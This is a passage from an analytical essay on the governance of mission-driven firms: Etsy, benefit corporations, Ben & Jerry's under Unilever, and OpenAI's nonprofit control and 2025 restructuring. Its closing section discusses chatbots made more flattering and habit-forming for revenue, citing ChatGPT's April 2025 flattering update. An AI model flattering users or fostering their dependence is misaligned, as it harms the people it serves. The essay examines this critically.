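Investors were only partly to blame for what went wrong. In Quartz, Nikita Mitchell, who describes herself as an evangelist for mission-driven companies, blamed the business model and careless spending. Etsy had spent $40 million on an office with rain-fed green walls before it made a profit, and a site that sold only handmade goods could not grow as fast as a listed company's shareholders expect. The dates partly support her. According to Etsy's *Form S-1*, its filing to go public, the company had let sellers use outside manufacturers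 since October 2013, a year and a half before the listing and while it held the B Corp label. Gunther (2017) wrote in *B Corporations, at a crossroads* that the board would probably not seek conversion. That was in April 2017, before Silverman took over as chief executive. Silverman announced the decision, but the previous leadership had probably come close to making it.

### What sellers paid and what buyers found

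The clearest change for sellers was higher fees. In July 2018 Etsy raised its fee on each sale from 3.5% to 5% and began to charge it on postage too, so that sellers could not avoid it by setting low prices and high shipping costs, as Sperling (2018) reported in *Etsy Plans to Raise Seller Fees and Invest More in Attracting Buyers*. In 2020 Etsy began to advertise sellers' goods on other websites. Anyone selling at least $10,000 a year had to take part and pay 12% of any sale that came through these advertisements. In April 2022 Etsy raised the basic fee to 6.5%.

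The table applies these rates to a $40 bowl with $10 postage. It leaves out smaller charges, such as those for processing payments.

| Rule in force | Etsy's fee | Seller's share of the $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018: 3.5% of the price | $1.40 | $48.60 |
| From July 2018: 5% of price and postage | $2.50 | $47.50 |
| From April 2022: 6.5% of price and postage | $3.25 | $46.75 |
| From April 2022, through a compulsory advertisement: 6.5% plus 12% | $9.25 | $40.75 |

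A higher fee can still leave a seller better off if the money brings in more buyers. Etsy spent $78 million on marketing in 2017 and planned to spend more than $110 million in 2018. In 2022 it said the fee increase would pay for marketing, customer support and the removal of listings that broke its rules. But some sellers who made everything by hand already had as many orders as they could fill, so extra advertising did not help them.

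Sellers answered the 2022 increase with a week-long strike, which Thier (2022) described in *Thousands of Etsy sellers are planning a strike*. Its size is uncertain. Fortune (2022) wrote of 47,000 upset vendors, while WHYY, in *Etsy sellers protest fees by halting their sales for a week*, counted about 20,000 sellers as supporters. Both figures are under 1% of the 5.3 million sellers Etsy then had. The strikers also wanted Etsy to remove people who resold factory goods as their own designs.

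Buyers also noticed the factory goods, and later the AI-made ones. Wahba (2026), in *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings*, reports that the number of active buyers peaked at about 93 million in 2023 and fell to 86.5 million by the end of 2025. Kruti Patel Goyal took over as chief executive at the start of 2026, and in October she began to require at least one unedited photograph of the real product in most listings. Etsy had just recorded its first rise in active buyers in two years. In that quarter it took in $692.5 million on $2.65 billion of goods sold, or about 26 cents for every dollar buyers spent.

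Within days of the photograph rule, Etsy changed its terms to say that it and its partners could use members' content to train AI. Some long-standing sellers closed their shops just before Christmas, including the stationery company Cognitive Surplus, which had made 67,000 sales on the site over 13 years. On November 23 Goyal promised that nobody would use sellers' work to train models that copy their products. *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Etsy and its partners may still use sellers' work to train AI for other purposes, under a permanent, free licence.

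So an ordinary corporation did act on quality after millions of buyers had left. Glaeser and Shleifer would expect reputation and competition to have this effect, although it took years. Sellers have less of this protection because a seller who leaves Etsy loses her reviews and regular customers, while a buyer can leave in a minute.

It is hard to say how much a PBC's board would have done differently. The board would have had to weigh the sellers' interests before each fee increase, and the $9.25 might have been lower if the directors had cared enough. But the same shareholders would have elected those directors, and nothing in the statute would have kept Dickerson in his job. Fisch and Solomon call Etsy "real evidence" that market forces can take over the PBC form. Since Etsy never adopted the form, it is better evidence that a private certification may not survive pressure from investors,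 and that a company's commitments should be made binding before it sells shares to the public.

### How many there are and how many report

Nobody knows how many benefit corporations exist. The most recent attempt to count them is in *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), by the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship at New York University. The center could confirm public data in only twelve states and the District of Columbia, where it found 6,824 companies, including 3,057 in Colorado and 2,170 in New York. Delaware, probably one of the states with the most benefit corporations, publishes no list.

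Many of the companies in the count may exist mainly on paper. Only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing in April 2026, which roughly means they had kept up with the state's filing requirements. Excluding the rest of Colorado's companies brings the confirmed total below 4,800.

The best-known finding about how benefit corporations behave comes from the law professor J. Haskell Murray. He collected a sample by hand from four states that required a public benefit report and found in 2015 that only 8% of the companies had produced one. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) cites his result as a reason for investors to think that the reporting duty will not interfere with profit. None of the four states required companies to file the report with the government or set a penalty for failing to produce it.

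A reporting rate of eight percent is dismal, but some of the companies that didn't report may have barely begun to trade. The figure also dates from the first years of benefit corporations and covers mostly small private companies. A large company watched by lawyers and journalists would find it harder to skip the report, though it could still choose measures that made it look good.

### Why profit-seeking investors fund them

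Dorff, Hicks and Solomon studied whether ordinary venture capital funds, which have their own duty to earn a return, would invest in PBCs. They obtained a full list from Delaware's Secretary of State, looked up each company in a commercial database of private investments, and kept those that had raised money between 2013 and 2019. These 295 companies had raised more than $2.5 billion from 1,076 investors in 707 rounds of funding.

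Most of the companies were small. The median company had raised money twice, and the average round in 2019 was about $8.6 million. A single round at the insurer Lemonade raised as much as $300 million, more than a tenth of the total using the $2.5 billion figure. The investors included many conventional profit-seeking funds and funds with a social aim. They put slightly less into each round than into ordinary companies at the same stage, and they favoured businesses that sell to consumers.

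Investors' preference for benefit corporations in consumer businesses worried Dorff and his colleagues, because it fits what they call purpose washing. A company that sells ice cream or insurance to the public gains more from sounding virtuous than one that sells valves to factories, so investors who thought of the form as advertising would prefer it in consumer businesses. But the same pattern would appear if consumers valued a real public benefit and paid extra for it. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, because they measured who received money and how much, not how the companies treated anyone.

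A fund might also have less suspicious reasons not to mind the PBC form. American venture investment grew from $7.3 billion in 1995 to nearly $120 billion in 2018, and Dorff and his colleagues think the number of good start-ups did not grow as fast. An investor who badly wants a share of a promising company may accept its founder's unusual certificate of incorporation. Some good works also cost little. Warby Parker, an eyewear company that is not a PBC, gives away a pair of glasses for each pair it sells, but the donated pairs are much cheaper.

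The study is mildly good news for a founder with a serious purpose, because she can write that purpose into the certificate of incorporation and still raise money from mainstream funds. But the funds may have agreed because they did not expect the benefit corporation form to cost them money.

### What listed companies promise

By April 2021 four PBCs were publicly traded. Laureate Education, a chain of for-profit colleges, listed in 2017, and Lemonade and the food company Vital Farms followed in 2020. Veeva was already listed when it became a PBC in early 2021. Lemonade's shares rose 139% on their first day, so the form evidently did not deter investors.

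Fisch and Solomon read the purposes that the largest PBCs, listed and private, had written into their certificates of incorporation. They thought that in most cases a shareholder could not use the wording to tell whether the company was keeping its promise. Lemonade, for example, aimed to become "the world's most loved insurance company", without specifying by whom or for what. One of Vital Farms' purposes is to bring joy to its customers.

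Veeva's certificate is longer but not much stricter. It commits the company to providing products intended to make its customers' industries more productive, and to creating good jobs in the communities where it operates. A software company that sells useful software and pays its engineers well already does both. A purpose so close to the company's ordinary business would rarely require the directors to give anything up.

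Fisch and Solomon found one purpose in their sample that an outsider could objectively measure. It was MPower Financing's promise to lend to students from low-income backgrounds. But the shareholders who sued over MPower's refinancing in *Drakes Landing* did not argue that the board had neglected students, which suggests that a measurable promise is of little use in court unless a plaintiff cares about it.

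Vague wording also does less damage than Fisch and Solomon suggest, because the directors' balancing duty covers Lemonade's policyholders whatever its certificate promises. It matters more to a shareholder or journalist who wants to show the company has broken a promise.

Fisch and Solomon conclude that a listed PBC will probably behave like any other listed company, because shareholders still elect the board and can still sell their shares. They base this prediction on the structure of the law and offer little evidence of how companies have behaved. Their two detailed examples of a purpose giving way are Etsy and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's before its sale, and neither was a PBC at the time.

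Fisch and Solomon's shorter examples of actual PBCs are mixed. Lemonade keeps a fixed share of each premium, pays claims from the rest and gives what is left to charities that customers choose. The company says this leaves it no reason to fight customers over claims. If the arrangement works as described, it addresses a real conflict of interest in insurance and does more for customers than the sentence about love. The donations came to $631,000 in 2019, about 1% of revenue. Fisch and Solomon consider this small beside what traditional insurers give, although it is fairly generous for a company that had never made a profit. Kickstarter, which helps artists raise money, gives 5% of its profits to the arts and to fighting inequality, but it opposed its employees' union and allegedly dismissed two of the organisers.

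Listed PBCs could add clauses that make it harder to give up PBC status. All of them were incorporated in Delaware in 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), so any without such clauses could give up the status easily under Delaware law. Even a company that stays a PBC can quietly drop its public benefit aim when investors pressure it.

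### Two boards with the same freedom

In early 2026 the Pentagon offered military contracts to two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms that gave it wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused in a dispute over protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed with an additional restriction and said its contract had stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic had been negotiating. The Grunin Center's report concludes that the PBC form "did not function as a governance constraint" in this case.

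That seems right for OpenAI. The benefit corporation form permitted either answer, but it may have made refusal a little easier for Anthropic, whose directors did not need a business reason to turn down revenue.

Laws that only permit directors to consider people other than shareholders seem to have changed even less, since directors made little use of them in the company sales that Bebchuk and Tallarita describe. A PBC's board has a duty to consider these other groups, so the result does not apply to it directly. Research on the terms of sales could also miss a board that quietly turned away a buyer who would have treated these groups worse. Still, directors who never use this freedom when they have nothing to lose by trying are unlikely to use it when shareholders object.

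### Evidence that the form helps

Supporters of the benefit corporation form mostly point to its effects inside a company. *A Strong First Step* (2026), an article in the *Southwestern Law Review*, argues that the reporting duty gives companies that take it seriously a regular chance to review the year's decisions and do better. It adds that committing to the form helps build a culture that respects the company's purpose. Neither effect depends on a lawsuit, so the lack of successful suits does not count against the argument. For example, an engineer who joins a company because of its public purpose may well object when a manager asks her to make the product more addictive.

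Some companies fit this description. King Arthur Flour publishes one of the most detailed benefit reports that Fisch and Solomon found. But its employees own the whole company, and they might have written an equally careful report under any legal form.

Every comparison between benefit corporations and other companies has the same problem, because founders choose the legal form. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have founders who care a great deal about their customers. Those companies treat customers well 80% of the time, the other 800 do so 40% of the time, and the legal form has no effect. Suppose also that 100 of the caring founders adopt the benefit corporation form, along with 20 of the others.

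Of the 120 benefit corporations, 88 (73.3%) will treat customers well, 80 from the first group and 8 from the second. Of the remaining 880 companies, 392 (44.5%) will do so. A researcher comparing benefit corporations with the other companies would find a gap of about 29 percentage points and might credit the law with all of it.

Purpose washing has the opposite effect. If companies with something to hide become benefit corporations to improve their reputations, benefit corporations could look no better than average even when the duty improves each of them a little. This makes a disappointing result as hard to interpret as an encouraging one.

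Following the same company over time removes some of this problem, since its industry and history stay the same. But companies seldom change only their legal form. Veeva's co-founder controlled the votes when it converted, so any later improvement in its conduct might have come from whatever made him want to convert. In 2017 Etsy lost its B Corp label, its chief executive and a fifth of its staff, and it gained new investors. Etsy's case alone can't show which of these changes led to the higher fees.

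A better test would compare companies whose shareholders narrowly approved a conversion with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected one, because the two groups would otherwise be much alike. Activists have put such proposals to shareholders at Chevron, Bank of America and 3M, among others, but a useful comparison needs many close votes. It would also need to measure how the companies treated people, whereas Murray counted reports, Dorff and his colleagues counted investments, and Fisch and Solomon read certificates. To find out whether customers gained, someone would have to look at what they bought, what they paid and whether they later regretted it.

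## Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Etsy's shareholders could change the company's direction by replacing its directors. Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker known for its progressive causes, tried to prevent this when it sold itself to the consumer-goods group Unilever in 2000. It installed directors who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of the company's mission. Fried and Reiter (2026) call such directors "mission guardians" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Fried and Reiter know of only two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, where guardians and investors have had such sharply opposed aims from the start, and Ben & Jerry's has had this arrangement the longest.

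### The bargain of 2000

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million (Unilever, 2000), when the company's sales for the previous year were $237 million. As part of the deal, Unilever accepted an eleven-seat board at its new subsidiary. It filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine went to independent directors, at first the people who had run the company before the sale. The independent directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked it to.

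| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block a decision that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
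| Charitable giving | The board |

Delaware's PBC law does not specify which product decisions must reach the board, so the agreement went further in this respect. PBC status would have added little, because only Unilever, as the sole shareholder, could have sued its own subsidiary to enforce it.

The independent directors could block many actions but initiate very few, because the staff reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen. Still, people expected the arrangement to last. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the board was not going away and that "it isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

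### Two decades of private quarrels

For about twenty years, the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and contradict the social mission, and that Unilever then dropped the plan. The directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards excluding genetically modified ones, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief they filed jointly with the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

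This account comes from one side's court filings. If it is accurate, the guardians helped customers in a way that few mission statements do. Using cheaper ingredients is the kind of saving Glaeser and Shleifer had in mind, since the owner keeps the money and buyers may not notice for some time.

Relations with Unilever were often bad, and the independent directors at times considered suing. But the brand's sales grew by roughly 6% a year, without adjusting for inflation. Birchall (2026), in *'They ain't got no soul'*, puts them at $1.1 billion in 2025, about 4.6 times the 1999 figure.

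### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger could not easily comply because, according to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location. On July 19, 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

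The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes. The independent directors did not control the company's website, so they sent NBC their own statement disowning the official one.

Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, when his license was about to expire, Unilever settled by making him the permanent owner of the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the settlements, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew name.

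Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against. That case also ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the transfer had breached the 2000 agreement. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, for Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors had secured promises of at least $25 million for causes they supported.

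Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal picked, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, over the payments and over statements on Gaza that they said Unilever had blocked. They later added a complaint that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's.

### How the owner emptied the board

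In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a separate listed business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept a stake of just under 20%. Around the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, imposing a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining three left rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 the board consisted of two people linked to the owner.

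The 2000 agreement barred the owner from removing independent directors on its own initiative. Magnum says that it removed nobody and that the last three made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign. The former directors say that rewriting the eligibility rules amounts to removing them.

The directors' lawsuit has not settled the point. On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules and to sue on their own behalf over missed payments, but not to sue on the company's behalf. Castel wrote that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that these "do not include the right to sue" for the company, as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most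 of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

The agreement had a serious omission. It gave the board primary responsibility for the mission and the brand, but apparently not the right to defend either in court in the company's name.

Five days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors: a civil rights lawyer, the head of an economic equity institute, and an environmental advocate. ESG Dive reports that they join the chief executive and one other director. Co-founder Ben Cohen told the Vermont news site VTDigger that they seemed like very good people but that the company had added them illegally.

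The company stopped funding the older Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 2025 after a dispute over an audit, and the foundation plans to close by the end of 2026. In September, Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her duties, partly by steering about $350,000 of the foundation's money to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the accusations part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

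### Too little or too much

Critics of mission-driven boards usually expect them to do too little and give in to people who want profit, as in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's account of amoral drift. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but worry more about guardians who do too much.

Benefiting society is an open-ended goal, so a company cannot design a bonus that rewards guardians for achieving it, and investors cannot replace them. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because nobody has the power to correct them if they misjudge a situation or start a fight they cannot win.

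Guardians exist, in this argument, to make investors give up some profit, so harm to investors is not by itself a failure. The arrangement fails when guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and Zinger can now sell in the settlements indefinitely. They see the attempted dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI as a second case. At Anthropic, they argue, the shareholders' power to end the trust lowers this risk but makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

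The claim about investors is the weaker half of the argument. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value in July 2021, but the company published disappointing results at about the same time. The headline of one news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. New York's state pension fund, whose sale of Unilever shares drew much attention, held $111 million of shares in a company worth about $150 billion, or less than 0.1%. The lawsuits and political trouble certainly cost Unilever something, but Fried and Reiter do not separate that cost from the rest of the loss.

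Some of Magnum's investors have the opposite complaint. NorthStar Asset Management, which led a group of shareholders in a letter to Magnum's board, says the social mission is what makes the brand valuable. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also argues that customers and investors notice when a company abandons what made it worth buying. Ben & Jerry's sales do not support this view so far. They rose 9.2% in the second quarter of 2026, faster than those of Magnum's other main brands, although a reputation can take years to decline.

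The claim about the mission is harder to answer. The directors wanted to end sales in the settlements, but Unilever made the seller there permanent over their objections. If the directors had been able to override their investor, they would have blocked the transfer and got what they wanted, probably at a higher cost to Unilever. The episode may therefore be better evidence that the directors had too little power as guardians of the mission than that they had too much. Fried and Reiter partly allow for this, suggesting in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

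It is also unclear whether the directors were pursuing the mission the agreement set. That was the company's "historical social mission", which the articles of incorporation called "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter conclude that a position on Israel and the Palestinians fell outside it, since the listed priorities were matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and growth hormones in milk. The directors' lawyers point out that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. Hart and Zingales doubted that anyone could write a mission clear enough to enforce, and Ben & Jerry's mission was far more detailed than a promise to benefit humanity.

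### How much one ice-cream company can prove

Only two companies have had guardians whom investors could not dismiss, and both went through a public crisis. This is limited evidence against such guardians, because even if each company had only a 30% chance of a crisis, there would be a 9% chance of both having one. Fried and Reiter also built their theory around these cases, so the cases are not an independent test of it. They acknowledge the small number of cases and say that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

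Judgment of the experiment also depends on how much weight its first twenty years receive. Fried and Reiter write that it "ended in spectacular failure", which fairly describes the ending. But a founder selling her company might gladly accept two decades in which the factory stays open and the ingredients stay good, even if the arrangement then collapses. Most buyers would have promised her much less. Measuring what the arrangement achieved would require knowing what Unilever would have done without the guardians, which nobody can observe.

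Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a related confidential arbitration, but he does not say which side called him. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's judgments, especially about the directors' motives. It matters less for the chronology, most of which rests on contracts, court filings and press reports that readers can check.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Mission-controlled companies can avoid this kind of conflict. Some, such as Bosch and Patagonia, have no outside investors to disagree with, but an AI company that needs billions of dollars can hardly copy them. The chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk are closer comparisons, since each has outside shareholders but is controlled by a charitable body. The Hershey Trust supports a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation makes grants, largely for research. Fried and Reiter argue that severe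 conflict cannot arise at these companies because the charitable bodies and the investors have largely the same aims, since both need the company to make money.

Suppose a foundation of this kind controlled, and owned 30% of, the chatbot company that could earn an extra $50 million a year by making its product more flattering. Refusing the change would cost the foundation up to $15 million a year that it could have spent on its school or grants. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no such stake, so a costly decision took no money from the causes they cared about.

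The foundation would probably get on well with the other shareholders, but it would give the chatbot's users less protection. It might be more patient than a fund that plans to sell next year, and therefore more careful with the product's reputation. But if flattering users is profitable even in the long run, the foundation has the same financial reason to approve it as any other shareholder, and it can spend the money on a good cause.

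## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its 2025 restructuring

For most of its history, OpenAI gave its directors more power over investors than Ben & Jerry's ever did. A nonprofit board ran the whole business, but the nonprofit stood to gain little unless the business made enormous sums. In October 2025, OpenAI narrowed the duty to put the mission first and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares, making the nonprofit more like the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk.

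### From a charity to a capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. It filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. The founders wanted to develop AI for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the directors chose their own successors.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, "benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers, former OpenAI employees and others who opposed the later restructuring. In Delaware, the state attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI that means everyone, according to the Delaware Department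 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI's directors wanted, so in 2019 they moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary. This allowed Microsoft to invest $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it. The operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", as Frazier notes in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025). It also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to Fried and Reiter.

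Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. If the multiple was 100, an investor who put in $10 million could keep up to $1 billion. If her stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Below the cap she kept every dollar, so the cap gave her no reason to oppose a feature that would earn the company another $50 million. Because the cap redirected profits only after a spectacular success, it did very little to reduce everyday commercial pressure.

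### The board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Altman learned on a video call at noon on November 17 that he was losing his job as chief executive and his seat on the board, minutes after Microsoft had found out.

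In its announcement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Fried and Reiter, drawing on press reports, think the board acted at least partly because it feared that he was commercialising products too hastily and telling it too little about this. Although the directors had complete legal authority over the company, they reportedly learned of the release of ChatGPT, its most important product, only after it happened.

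Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

On November 19 the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, signed it too. Altman got his job back, and all but one of the original directors eventually left.

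No investor had a vote that could have reversed Altman's dismissal, and the operating agreement supported a board that put the mission above profit. Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who lost partly because they lacked legal powers, OpenAI's directors had those powers, but they could not make anyone work for Altman's replacement. Microsoft's offer also made the staff's threat to leave easier to carry out, since they could all go to the same place.

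Fried and Reiter call the episode "double trouble" because it nearly wiped out the investors and because the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. It is unclear whether another board would have failed in the same way. OpenAI's board gave no example in its announcement of what Altman had concealed, and it might have kept more of the staff if it had explained itself. To overrule a popular chief executive, directors need at least the votes and the employees' support.

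### What changed in October 2025

Investors also pressed for a different structure. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business without profit caps, according to the Fletcher School. That December, OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and a separate nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science.

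The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted, and on May 5, 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. A follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to put the mission above everything else unless the certificate of incorporation creates one. The final restructuring, completed on October 28, creates that duty for some decisions.

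| | 2015 nonprofit | 2019 capped-profit company | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | The board chooses its own members | The same board, which also controls the company | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every PBC director |
| Mission against profit | No investors to satisfy | Mission first | Mission alone on safety and security, balancing on the rest |
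| Investors' returns | None | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial share | No for-profit company | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26% at closing, plus a right to more shares |
| Who can enforce the purpose | Attorneys general | Attorneys general | Attorneys general, over the Foundation and the agreed conditions; shareholders, over the balancing duty |

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation's special Class N stock gives it alone the right to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can replace them at any time. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", which confuses a share of the profits with the power to choose directors.

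Other shareholders did gain one power. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If that means two thirds of all shares and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote in favour, so Microsoft could block the removal by itself. The Foundation would also appoint the replacements for any directors removed. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's story of amoral drift could therefore buy every share except the Foundation's and still be unable to choose any directors.

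The nonprofit's financial stake in OpenAI may matter more than its votes. If OpenAI turned down a change to ChatGPT that would have brought in an extra $50 million a year, the nonprofit's share of that loss would be $1 million with a 2% stake, but $13 million with its 26% stake. The Foundation could have spent that money on medical research. At the end of 2025, it held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

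Those rights are a warrant that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would then be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation's holdings as aligning "long-term incentives around impact and growth". *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might be better off with caution, and I expect it to reward user growth in the same way.

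### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, because both supervise charities that operate in their states. They used that leverage to set 20 conditions. The California Department of Justice (2025) put its version into a signed agreement, and Delaware's version is nearly the same.

The most important condition is that the PBC's board must decide safety and security issues on the basis of the mission alone, without considering shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest". This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. On all other issues, the ordinary balancing duty applies.

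The second safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the Foundation's board. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its papers.

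Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they do not work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board itself decides whether a relationship is disqualifying. Within a year, a second Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, and the PBC's compliance officer helps provide that training.

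The PBC must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware's statute does not require. The Grunin Center notes that the agreement sets no metrics or outside benchmark for these reports, so OpenAI can choose what to measure.

Critics have objected that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The California agreement leaves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate unchanged and gives the public benefit corporation the same mission, so new wording elsewhere does not change the directors' legal duty.

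OpenAI differs most from an ordinary PBC in how its obligations are enforced. California can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco without owning shares, and both attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their charitable duties. Users still cannot sue over the board's duties. Frazier doubts that states have the resources and political will to enforce these obligations well.

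### Whether flattery and dependence count as safety

The published conditions do not define "safety and security". In the earlier example, a change makes a chatbot more flattering and harder to stop using, earns $50 million a year and harms 100,000 people. If that harm is a safety issue, OpenAI's directors must ignore the shareholders' $50 million when they decide. If it is an ordinary product matter, they may weigh the money against the harm, and Delaware law will protect almost any informed and disinterested decision they make.

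A narrow reading of "safety and security" has some support in how OpenAI manages risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, OpenAI stops further development when a model reaches critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. A chatbot that deepens a person's loneliness falls far below those thresholds. The phrase also appears beside references to AGI in the agreement, which suggests that the negotiators had large-scale dangers in mind.

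However, the agreement lets the SSC halt a model that has passed the thresholds, so its authority must extend beyond them. The agreement's next paragraph commits OpenAI to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" from developing and deploying AI. Dependence on a chatbot is an obvious risk to teenagers, and "others" can include adults. OpenAI (2026) lists "Youth safety" under "Safety" in its public policy agenda, next to the safety and security of its most advanced models.

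The paragraph about teenagers can also support the narrow reading. It does not mention the SSC or the rule against considering profit, and it calls only for OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a separate promise would have been unnecessary if the safety rule already covered these risks. The attorneys general could reply that they wanted to be certain of covering a risk that particularly worried them.

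The text probably covers emotional dependence when it threatens a user's health, and the case is strongest for minors. Sycophancy is more likely to count when a model encourages someone to stop taking medication than when it overpraises a poem. Ending every answer with a tempting question and selling advertising both look like ordinary product decisions, unless there is evidence that they injure people. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users came before these conditions, so it did not test them.

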